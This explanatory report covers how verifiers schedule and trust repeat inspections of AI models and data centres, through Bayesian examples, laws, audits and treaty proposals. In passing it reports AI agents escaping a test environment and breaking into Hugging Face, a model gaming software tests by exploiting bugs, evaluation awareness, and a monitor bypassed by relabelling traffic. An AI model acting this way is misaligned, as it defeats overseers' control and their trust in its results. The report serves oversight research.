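# Scheduling repeat inspections of AI systems and facilities when tests err and inspections cost money

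## What does scheduling repeat inspections of AI involve?

Scheduling repeat inspections of AI means deciding which data centres and models to examine, how long to wait before examining them again, and how much testing to do on each visit. A body that checks whether AI companies or states follow a rule has to make these choices because it cannot watch every data centre and model all the time. The choices are hard because an inspection costs money, can give the wrong answer, and covers only the days the inspectors were there.

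The verifier is the regulator, treaty organisation or independent auditor that inspects. The operator is the company or state that runs the facility or model. A violation is any breach, deliberate or accidental, of the rule being checked.

Inspection from inside AI companies is very new. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first case to March 2026, when one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving employee-like access that October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. Nobody therefore has a long enough record of visits to show how far apart inspections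 should be, so a verifier has to work out the interval from estimates of how often violations occur and how often tests fail.

### What inspectors examine, and how quickly the findings go out of date

At a facility, inspectors deal mostly with hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that AI chips are easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, could run a visit. The operator first hands over its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping logs. Inspectors then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the list. This works only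 if the agency has a record of which chips belong there, but US record-keeping rules do not generally require inventory logs.

Inspectors can use the number and type of chips a site declares to estimate how much power it should draw, then compare the estimate with the actual draw. A draw above the estimate suggests undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this method as power accounting.

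Inspectors can also check what the chips have been used for. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network traffic and power for billing, and software can use such signals to tell AI training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their workloads.

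A schedule of repeat inspections covers only the sites the verifier already knows about. Finding hidden data centres is a separate and large task. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research organisation Epoch AI searched only for large sites and located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

Inspectors of a model examine its capabilities (what it can do, including what it could help an attacker do), its safeguards (the monitors, permissions and sealed test environments around it) and its behaviour (whether it deceives its users or works against its overseers). Even a small fault can undermine a safeguard. When METR visited Anthropic, the monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic,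 so the monitor no longer covered it. Inspecting behaviour takes longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them.

Findings about models can go out of date faster than findings about chips. A count of chips stays correct until somebody moves hardware, which takes vehicles and labour and usually leaves paperwork. The use of those chips can change in an afternoon, since hardware that serves a finished model to customers today may be training a new one tomorrow. This is one reason the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for continuous on-site verification of chip use instead of separate visits.

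Models change faster still. Developers often deploy new versions internally, give them more tools and change how they monitor them. Even a model with unchanged weights can do more once it has better tools or more computing time per answer. During one training run of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which its reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research cited by Charnock and colleagues. An inspector who tested only an early version would have missed this increase. Findings about models therefore need a date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses risks from AI agents inside four developers, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March.

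### Three decisions

Limited budgets force inspectors to choose **whom to inspect**. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site chip inspection as effective but labour-intensive, and would reserve it for high-risk exports and cases where something looks wrong. Cheaper signals would narrow down which chips to inspect. One is the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server, which limits how far from the server the chip can be.

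A longer interval between inspections saves money but gives a violation more time to continue undetected. The detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery. If a violation begins the day after an inspection and the next one finds it, the delay is one day short of the interval. Each inspection that misses the violation adds another interval to the delay.

**When to stop testing within a visit.** METR and the research group Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They stayed six days because early drafts of their report had left questions open. Charnock and colleagues note that a fixed end date makes costs predictable but can cut off an unexpected line of inquiry. An open-ended visit avoids that problem but needs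 a stopping rule, or testing may continue after it has stopped revealing much.

The decisions draw on the same staff and money, so each extra day at one site means one less day at another or a later repeat inspection.

### Four kinds of timing

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four ways of fixing the date of a visit.

A visit *at the operator's discretion* takes place when the operator agrees to one, with no commitment to repeat it. METR's pilot at Anthropic was one example. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another, in which a nonprofit laboratory gets six weeks of access from early December 2026. A fuller assessment is intended for early 2027, but its details are still open. Such visits are easy to arrange and useful for trying out methods, but they are a weak source of lasting assurance because an operator may be most willing to invite inspectors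 when it expects a good report.

*Periodic* visits happen at a fixed interval, such as every three months. An Illinois law, SB 315, for example, requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. A fixed schedule allows comparison over time and lets everyone plan ahead, but it also gives an operator time to tidy its documents.

*Triggered* visits follow an event that may have made the last finding out of date, such as a jump in capability, a change in an agent's permissions, a serious incident or an anomaly in the power data. Six of the eight proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a version of this, the challenge inspection, which a party can demand when it suspects a breach. But often only the operator can see that a trigger has occurred, so the verifier depends on the operator to report it.

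For *random* visits, the verifier picks the date by chance and keeps it from the operator, who knows only the period in which a visit may come. Inspectors are then more likely to see ordinary working conditions, but vetting, supervision and secure equipment all have to be ready at short notice.

A verifier can combine these, for example by making periodic inspections and adding triggered visits in between. Charnock and colleagues regard even that as a stopgap and prefer evaluators who stay on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar arrangement, with at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. A resident team would still face a scheduling problem, because it has to decide which systems to test this month and which can wait.

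### Errors, and what a clean result is worth

The miss probability, β, is the chance that an inspection reports nothing when a violation is present, and the false-alarm probability, α, is the chance that it reports a violation when there is none. Power data could easily produce false alarms, because climate simulation and other heavy computing also draw large amounts of electricity for long periods. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power-based detection of AI training raises one. A single accuracy figure, like the 95% for workload classifiers, does not give either probability, because it combines misses and false alarms.

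The violation rate, λ, is the expected number of new violations per year at a facility or model that is now compliant. The belief, p, is the verifier's current probability that a violation is present, and it changes with evidence and time.

The running example is a hypothetical data centre with these values:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the visit | p | 10% |
| Miss probability | β | 0.2 |
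| False-alarm probability | α | 0.05 |
| Violation rate | λ | 0.2 per year |
| Cost of one inspection | | 3 units |
| Cost of wrongly stopping a compliant operator | | 20 units |

The numbers are illustrative and not based on measurements. The units are arbitrary, but it matters that halting an innocent operator costs nearly seven times as much as a visit.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 similar data centres have a violation, and inspectors miss it at 20 of them. Of the 900 compliant sites, 855 pass and 45 set off a false alarm. That makes 875 sites with a clean result, 20 of which have a violation. If inspectors report no violation at one of these data centres, the verifier's belief that it has one should therefore fall from 10% to 20/875, or 2.3%.

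In symbols this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

belief after a clean result = pβ / (pβ + (1−p)(1−α))

The numerator is the chance that a violation is present and the inspectors miss it. The denominator is the total chance of a clean result, which is the numerator plus the chance that the operator is compliant and passes. The values above give 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855) = 0.023.

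So one clean visit cuts the belief that there is a violation to less than a quarter of what it was, but not to zero. A second clean visit would cut it again, provided that the inspectors' misses are random. If a miss is systematic, the test fails to detect the violation however often they repeat it.

In the same example, 125 of the 1,000 sites set off an alarm, and 45 of those 125 are compliant. A verifier that halted every operator after one alarm would be wrong 36% of the time, so the example should include the cost of a wrongful stop.

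### How belief grows again between visits

A clean inspection result becomes weaker evidence of compliance as time passes, because a violation may have begun since. If violations arise at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, a compliant operator has a 1 − 0.2/365 chance of getting through any one day without a new violation. Multiplying that probability over 365 days gives about a 0.82 chance of getting through the year. In general, if violations arise at a rate of λ a year, the probability of no new violation in t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

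For the data centre to be compliant at time t, it must have been compliant after the visit, with probability 1−p, and it must have stayed so, with probability e^(−λt). The belief that a violation is present is whatever remains:

belief after t years = 1 − (1−p)e^(−λt)

Here p is the belief just after the visit, 2.3% in the example. The belief rises to 7.1% after three months, 11.6% after six and 20% after a year. It returns to the original 10% after about five months, when the verifier knows no more about the site than it did before spending 3 units on the visit.

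A better test would change this only slightly. Even if the inspection had been perfect and the belief afterwards exactly zero, the belief a year later would still be 18%, because nearly all of the doubt by then comes from the months since the visit rather than from the chance that the inspectors missed something. The violation rate matters far more. If a developer changes its model often, so that λ is 1 a year instead of 0.2, the same clean result lasts thirty days.

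The formula assumes that a violation lasts until somebody finds it, and that λ stays the same whatever the verifier does. The second assumption is reasonable for violations that arise by chance, because their timing doesn't depend on the inspection schedule. Examples include a monitor that stops covering some traffic after a software update and a training environment that rewards bad behaviour without anyone noticing.

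An operator who knows the inspection schedule may start a violation the day after the inspectors leave and clear up before they return. The operator can also plan ways to deceive inspectors during a visit. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the allegations, the scheme replaced servers that had already left for China with non-working replicas, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm while the inspectors were there. For an operator like this, β is much higher than 0.2, and λ is no longer constant because the date of the violation depends on the dates of the visits.

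## What do current rules and proposals say about when AI is checked again?

Under most current rules, AI companies re-examine their own models and decide which changes are big enough to require it. From 2028, however, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Outside evaluators also work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but only because the companies agreed to it. Researchers have proposed stricter arrangements, including permanent teams of evaluators and an international inspectorate that would respond automatically to anomalies in computing data.

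### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models that can do many different tasks and could cause large-scale harm. Companies can follow the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they meet these duties, but the Code is voluntary and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. From then, the Commission can request information, access models and have them recalled. These powers let the Commission step in when something needs attention, but they don't create a programme of regular visits.

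Under the Code, companies do the regular checks themselves. They run quick evaluations, which they can automate, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. These can be dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development, or changes in who can use the model or what tools it has. The company chooses the trigger points but has to describe and justify them in a written safety framework. It must send the full framework, and any update, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. If the quick evaluations, monitoring after release or a serious incident suggest more risk, the company has to widen or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one.

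In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks a model poses, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this at least before putting a model on the market, and again when certain changes make its last report to the AI Office out of date. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that it judges still appropriate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must go through this process at every major deployment decision, including a significant update to a model already on the market.

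The Code leaves much of the scheduling to companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might do this. The developer runs quick evaluations every time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles. It also runs them after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools, opens it to new teams or uses it for important internal operations.

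The hypothetical developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip a repeat only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

The six-month limit would rarely matter for a company that releases new models often. Once a stronger model is out, the old one may no longer be among the company's most capable, in which case the limit stops applying to it even if many customers still use it. New releases and material changes would then prompt nearly all the full assessments. The exception for unchanged models is a problem because a company can only know that capabilities have not changed by testing them. It would have to rely on the quick evaluations, which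 the Code does not require to meet the standards for full ones.

Commission guidelines quoted by METR treat everything a company develops from one large pre-training run (the long first phase of training) as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the company can't escape these duties by calling an updated model a new one. The lifecycle starts when the run starts, which means the duty to assess begins well before release.

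Under the European Commission's Code, a company reviews its safety framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or that its staff are not following it. Such reasons include a new way of developing models, weaker safeguards, and a serious incident or near miss, including one involving a similar model from another company. The review covers any failures to follow the framework and how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months.

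Under the Code, findings can also expire because conditions change, regardless of the date. Before releasing a model, the company must report why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It also describes its development plans for the model over the next six months and estimates when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. A regulator could use these statements to plan the next check. For example, if a company's reasoning depends on the model having no internet access, the regulator would know to ask again when that changes. The weakness is that the company writes the conditions and is usually the first to know when one has been met.

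After a model's release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Evaluators with standing access could rerun the same tests after each update without arranging a new visit. They can also publish their findings, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

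Serious incidents have the shortest deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) indicator on incident reporting, companies must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. A verifier can use these reports as triggers for a new check, with a known maximum delay, but that limit only applies to incidents the company has noticed.

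### Illinois, California and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), passed in 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The engrossed bill, an earlier version than the signed act, defines large frontier developers as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

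The audit mainly checks whether the company does what the law and its own safety framework require. In the engrossed bill, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses its internal controls. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These provisions do not require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran the evaluations it had promised without finding out whether those evaluations would catch a dangerous capability.

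The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so it will know when the audit is coming. It can't make payment depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Besides the annual audit, the developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. But the developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the developer effectively chooses which modifications require a report.

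The engrossed bill also leaves a gap for models that a company uses only internally. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone does not require a transparency report. Instead, every three months the company sends the state's emergency management agency summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the agency and the attorney general in writing.

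Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state much faster, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes an anonymous channel through which an employee can report problems, with monthly updates to that employee and quarterly summaries for the company's officers and directors.

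According to Davis Wright Tremaine, neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Skadden describes the Illinois law as otherwise broadly similar to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. So all three states require companies to disclose how they manage frontier risks, but only Illinois requires annual independent audits.

An annual audit suits slow-changing matters, such as who has authority over safety decisions, better than it suits an agent's permissions, which staff can change in minutes. In the running example, belief in a violation reached 20% a year after a clean visit. With a violation rate of 1 a year, it would reach 24% after three months and 64% after a year.

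### What the companies have promised

Before September 2026, the main AI companies had said little about when outsiders would examine them. Charnock and colleagues quote three companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluation "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". None of these phrases sets a date for an evaluation or for repeating it.

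The pledges of September 2026 were more specific about access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an external review team ongoing access, with desks in the company's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk assessors. He also agreed that Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the team's reports but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

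Both companies that made a pledge have begun to act on it, Anthropic with METR's team and OpenAI with its four outside assessors. The OpenAI pilots with announced lengths are temporary, so they are not yet a permanent presence. All these arrangements are voluntary, and a company could have fewer visits next year without breaking any of the laws described above.

### Proposals for outside auditors

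Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent team to repeated visits because nobody independent is watching between visits. A permanent team also doesn't have to negotiate access and learn the company's systems again each time, and it can start investigating an incident immediately.

Evaluators who stay can also check whether a repair worked. At Anthropic, METR found that the company was not monitoring calls made by subagents, AI agents that other agents start to do part of a task. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. An evaluator who leaves soon after a fix may not learn until the next visit whether later changes to the system undid it.

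Other industries already have permanent inspectors. In the United States, a meat plant must have a federal inspector continuously present while it slaughters animals for human food, and the main bank regulator keeps staff on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. These examples show that companies can operate with inspectors present, but they are weaker evidence that AI companies will accept inspectors. Federal law gives meat and bank inspectors their access, while AI evaluators have to negotiate theirs with the company.

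The main objections to a permanent team are that it ties up evaluators who could be working elsewhere, and that people who share an office with a company's staff for years may go easy on them. Charnock et al. suggest that the team's off-site colleagues should periodically review its findings. They also accept that permanent access is hard to justify where systems change slowly and periodic visits would give similar assurance, but they expect such cases to be uncommon.

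Where a permanent team isn't yet possible, they recommend periodic visits of flexible length. A visit would end when the evaluators had completed an agreed set of tests or reached an agreed level of confidence on each question. A maximum length could keep it from running indefinitely. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and the developer would publish its plans for acting on them.

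One of their suggestions could help set the date of the next check. Evaluators could ask a company's alignment researchers whether current techniques will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready if not. If most of the researchers doubted that a technique would stay reliable for six months, it would make little sense to wait a year before checking again. The answers would be forecasts by employees, so evaluators would still need to test the techniques themselves.

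Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, share the concern about findings going out of date, warning that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals, and return after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as system settings and how a model behaves for customers.

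Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and would lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. This is close to the EU rule that companies must say when their reasoning would no longer hold, except that auditors would write the assumptions and software could check some of them every day. For instance, a finding about an agent's permissions could lapse as soon as someone changed the permissions file. People would still need to check other assumptions, such as that managers take safety warnings seriously.

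Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2, auditors use more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

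The levels do not determine how often to repeat an audit. A more thorough audit lowers the miss probability, particularly when the operator is trying to deceive the auditors, but even a perfect audit goes out of date. A verifier with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between one audit at a high level and several at a lower one.

### Treaty designs

An international verifier faces the added problem that the operator may be a state. Most of the treaty proposals already mentioned allow challenge inspections, and one requires continuous verification of chip use.

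*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties with many members used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by states.

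From this they derive a design with three layers:

- A global network continuously monitors electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteer.
- Inspectors visit sites when the network picks up an anomaly or a state asks them to, and make routine visits to the most important facilities.
- Certain anomalies in computing data automatically start a challenge inspection, without any state having to make an accusation.

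The trigger is automatic because states have historically been unwilling to call for a challenge inspection when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. Taking that decision away from governments would solve the problem only if the trigger were accurate. If a network checked 1,300 compliant facilities every month and each check had the running example's 5% false-alarm probability, inspectors would face 780 false alarms a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at just over 1,300 nuclear facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work.

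The treaty data records how negotiators designed each inspection system, not how well it worked, so it is better evidence of what governments will agree to than of what catches violations. AI also changes faster than most of what arms inspectors check. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures date from 1997 and still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change over cycles of 6 to 24 months. An AI treaty would therefore need to schedule revisions to its inspection methods as well as the inspections themselves.

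### Which intervals come with reasons

Few of these documents give reasons for the intervals they set. METR's example framework, for instance, lists trigger points, including each doubling of effective compute, followed by a bracketed placeholder for the developer's justification.

| Source | Who checks | When | Reason given for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, quick evaluations | Developer | At trigger points it chooses | Developer must supply one |
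| European Commission, framework review | Developer | Every 12 months, or sooner if problems appear | Reasons for going sooner, none for 12 months |
| METR, example framework | Developer | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | None for six months |
| Illinois General Assembly, audit | Auditor hired by the developer | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Illinois General Assembly, internal-use summary | Developer | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | None |
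| Charnock and colleagues | Evaluators inside the company | Continuously, with reports at least quarterly | Speed of change, but nothing specific to a quarter |
| Brundage and colleagues | Independent auditors | At intervals, after major changes and by continuous monitoring | How fast each part changes, but no lengths |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Treaty inspectors | Routinely at top sites, and after anomalies or requests | Past treaties, but no length for the routine interval |

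The best-argued proposals don't specify an interval between inspections, and the documents that do specify one don't show how it was chosen. A round number can still be sensible, since annual audits fit company budgets and reporting, and a legislature may prefer a date that everyone understands to a formula. But nobody has derived these intervals from how often violations occur or how long they take to cause harm, as nuclear inspectors try to do with their timeliness goals.

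### How much time evaluators get

A schedule also has to allow enough time for each visit, and evidence so far suggests that evaluators often don't get it. METR's three weeks at Anthropic were enough for one person to examine most of the questions about which agents the company monitored and how accurately. But METR's public account doesn't mention testing what happened after a monitor raised an alarm. Charnock and colleagues consider that step essential because an alarm is useful only if someone reads it in time.

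The investigation at OpenAI was under more time pressure. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to review about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. Extra days alone would not have removed every limit, because the investigators also could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

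These are only two visits, one a pilot and the other a response to an emergency, and neither shows how many more faults a longer stay would have uncovered. But they show that the amount of material can far exceed what a small team can read, a problem that a verifier covering many companies would have repeatedly.

Hiring more evaluators will be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Rules meant to protect independence could shrink the supply further. Evaluators who must rotate between companies need time to learn each new system, and a ban on joining a company soon after assessing it makes the job less attractive.

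A clean result is weaker evidence of compliance when inspectors have too little time. Suppose inspectors in the running example have time to examine only half of the places where a violation could be, and any violation is equally likely to be in either half. They would miss a violation in the half they skip and have a 0.2 chance of missing one in the half they examine, so the overall miss probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A clean result would then reduce the verifier's belief in a violation from 10% to only 6.6%, compared with 2.3% after a complete inspection.

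## How far can a clean inspection result be trusted?

How much a clean result proves depends on how often the test misses violations, and nobody has measured that for most AI inspections. The few published figures come from small samples or cooperating operators. A verifier can make up for random misses by inspecting again, but needs a different method to catch violations that the test misses systematically.

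### Finding undeclared data centres

When a verifier searches a country for undeclared sites, its miss probability is the chance that it fails to find a hidden data centre. The closest thing to a measurement comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts (MW), roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. It missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. With only four such sites, the result is consistent with a true miss probability anywhere from about 40% to 100% for sites this small.

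The drop at 10 MW has a physical cause. A site that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits inside a 12-metre container. Photographing sites this small again would not help, because they have no distinctive features.

Some large sites lack the usual signs too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres describes a standard Amazon design with no obvious cooling fans outside. Such a building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI looked for Amazon's Mississippi sites in satellite images only after learning of them from a newspaper.

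Sites too small for satellites to find can also do more computing each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 MW today would need about 6 MW next year and 4 MW the year after. Developers may also be able to spread training over several sites of 5,000 chips, each below the 10 MW detection threshold.

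Two other figures could be mistaken for detection rates. Epoch AI now estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, well above the 15% of chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's account. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so much of the capacity missing from its database is at sites it did not try to find.

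The second figure, on smuggled chips, comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips) diverted to China by the end of 2025. The paper's median estimate of the true total is 660,000, so the public evidence accounts for about 45% of it. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the share could be nearly everything or less than a fifth. Prosecutors and journalists gathered this evidence, and inspectors with legal access might find a larger share.

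*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a more hopeful estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that two cooperating governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mainly through power use and sales records. The figure comes from a model, and nobody has tried such a search. Even if it is right, the remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million frontier chips would be about 300,000, enough for thirty clusters of 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think that an operator who actively conceals a site might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult.

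### Checking what declared chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one way for a verifier to check whether the chips at a declared site did the work the operator says they did. The verifier reruns part of the declared work on trusted chips and compares the results. Sensors such as power meters show whether the declared work accounts for all the work the site did. If it doesn't, the operator may have left something out.

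A verifier can calculate part of the miss probability for this check before it starts. Suppose an operator has falsified 1% of its records and inspectors rerun 100 of them, chosen at random. The chance that they choose no false records is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they rerun 300, the chance falls to about 5%. The same calculation works for a sample of serial numbers.

The rest of the miss probability is the chance that a false record passes even when inspectors pick it. No formula gives this chance, so somebody has to measure it in trials. Baker and colleagues report that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the replica servers had convincing serial-number stickers, so reading more stickers would not have helped.

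*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a device that would sit on the cables leading out of a computing cluster and is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undeclared work through them. By the paper's estimate, a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device's error rate will be unknown until someone builds one and tries to defeat it.

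The 95% accuracy that Ansari cites for workload classifiers is not enough to calculate the probability of missing a violation. If 10 of 1,000 workloads are prohibited, a classifier that approves them all is 99% accurate but misses every violation.

Estimates of power use made from outside a site have a known margin of error. Epoch AI estimates how much power a site's computers can use mainly from the cooling equipment visible in images, and believes it is within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. A site that it puts at 100 MW could therefore be anywhere from 71 to 140 MW. An operator could add 20 MW of undeclared chips and stay within that range, even though satellites can find a site half that size. Meters inside the building should be much more accurate, but a verifier would still need to know how much power the declared work ought to use.

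Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues expect them to be ready soonest but consider their effectiveness unclear. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, while the success of interviews depends on how well those people can lie.

### Testing what a model can do

A model that fails a test of a dangerous capability may lack it, may have refused to use it, or may not have been asked in the right way. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, advises testers to word the same question in several ways and to distinguish refusals from inability. It also warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early model that the developer has not yet fine-tuned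 (trained further for particular uses).

An honest success on a test shows that the capability exists, but a failure shows only that these testers did not find it in the time they had, which is often short. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that, according to some testers, companies now give them days instead of weeks before a release. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

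Nobody knows how often testers miss a capability for these reasons, because finding out would require knowing everything the model can do. A verifier could get a minimum figure by keeping a frozen copy of each model, testing it again a year later with better techniques, and counting the capabilities the first test missed.

As a shortcut, developers can clear a new model by showing that it is no more capable than one they already consider safe, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. If the assessment of the older model missed something, the new model's result will repeat the mistake. Another kind of test checks whether a model can help with the steps that experts consider the main obstacles to, say, making a biological weapon. Its clean results are reliable only if the experts picked the right steps.

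The test questions can be wrong. If a quarter of the answer keys reject correct answers, a perfect model scores 75%, and a rule that calls for action at 80% never takes effect. Mistakes can also raise a score, for example when a bug in the test environment lets a model get credit for a task it hasn't solved.

Scoring can matter more than anything else. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. The result therefore depended on how METR counted those attempts:

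| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

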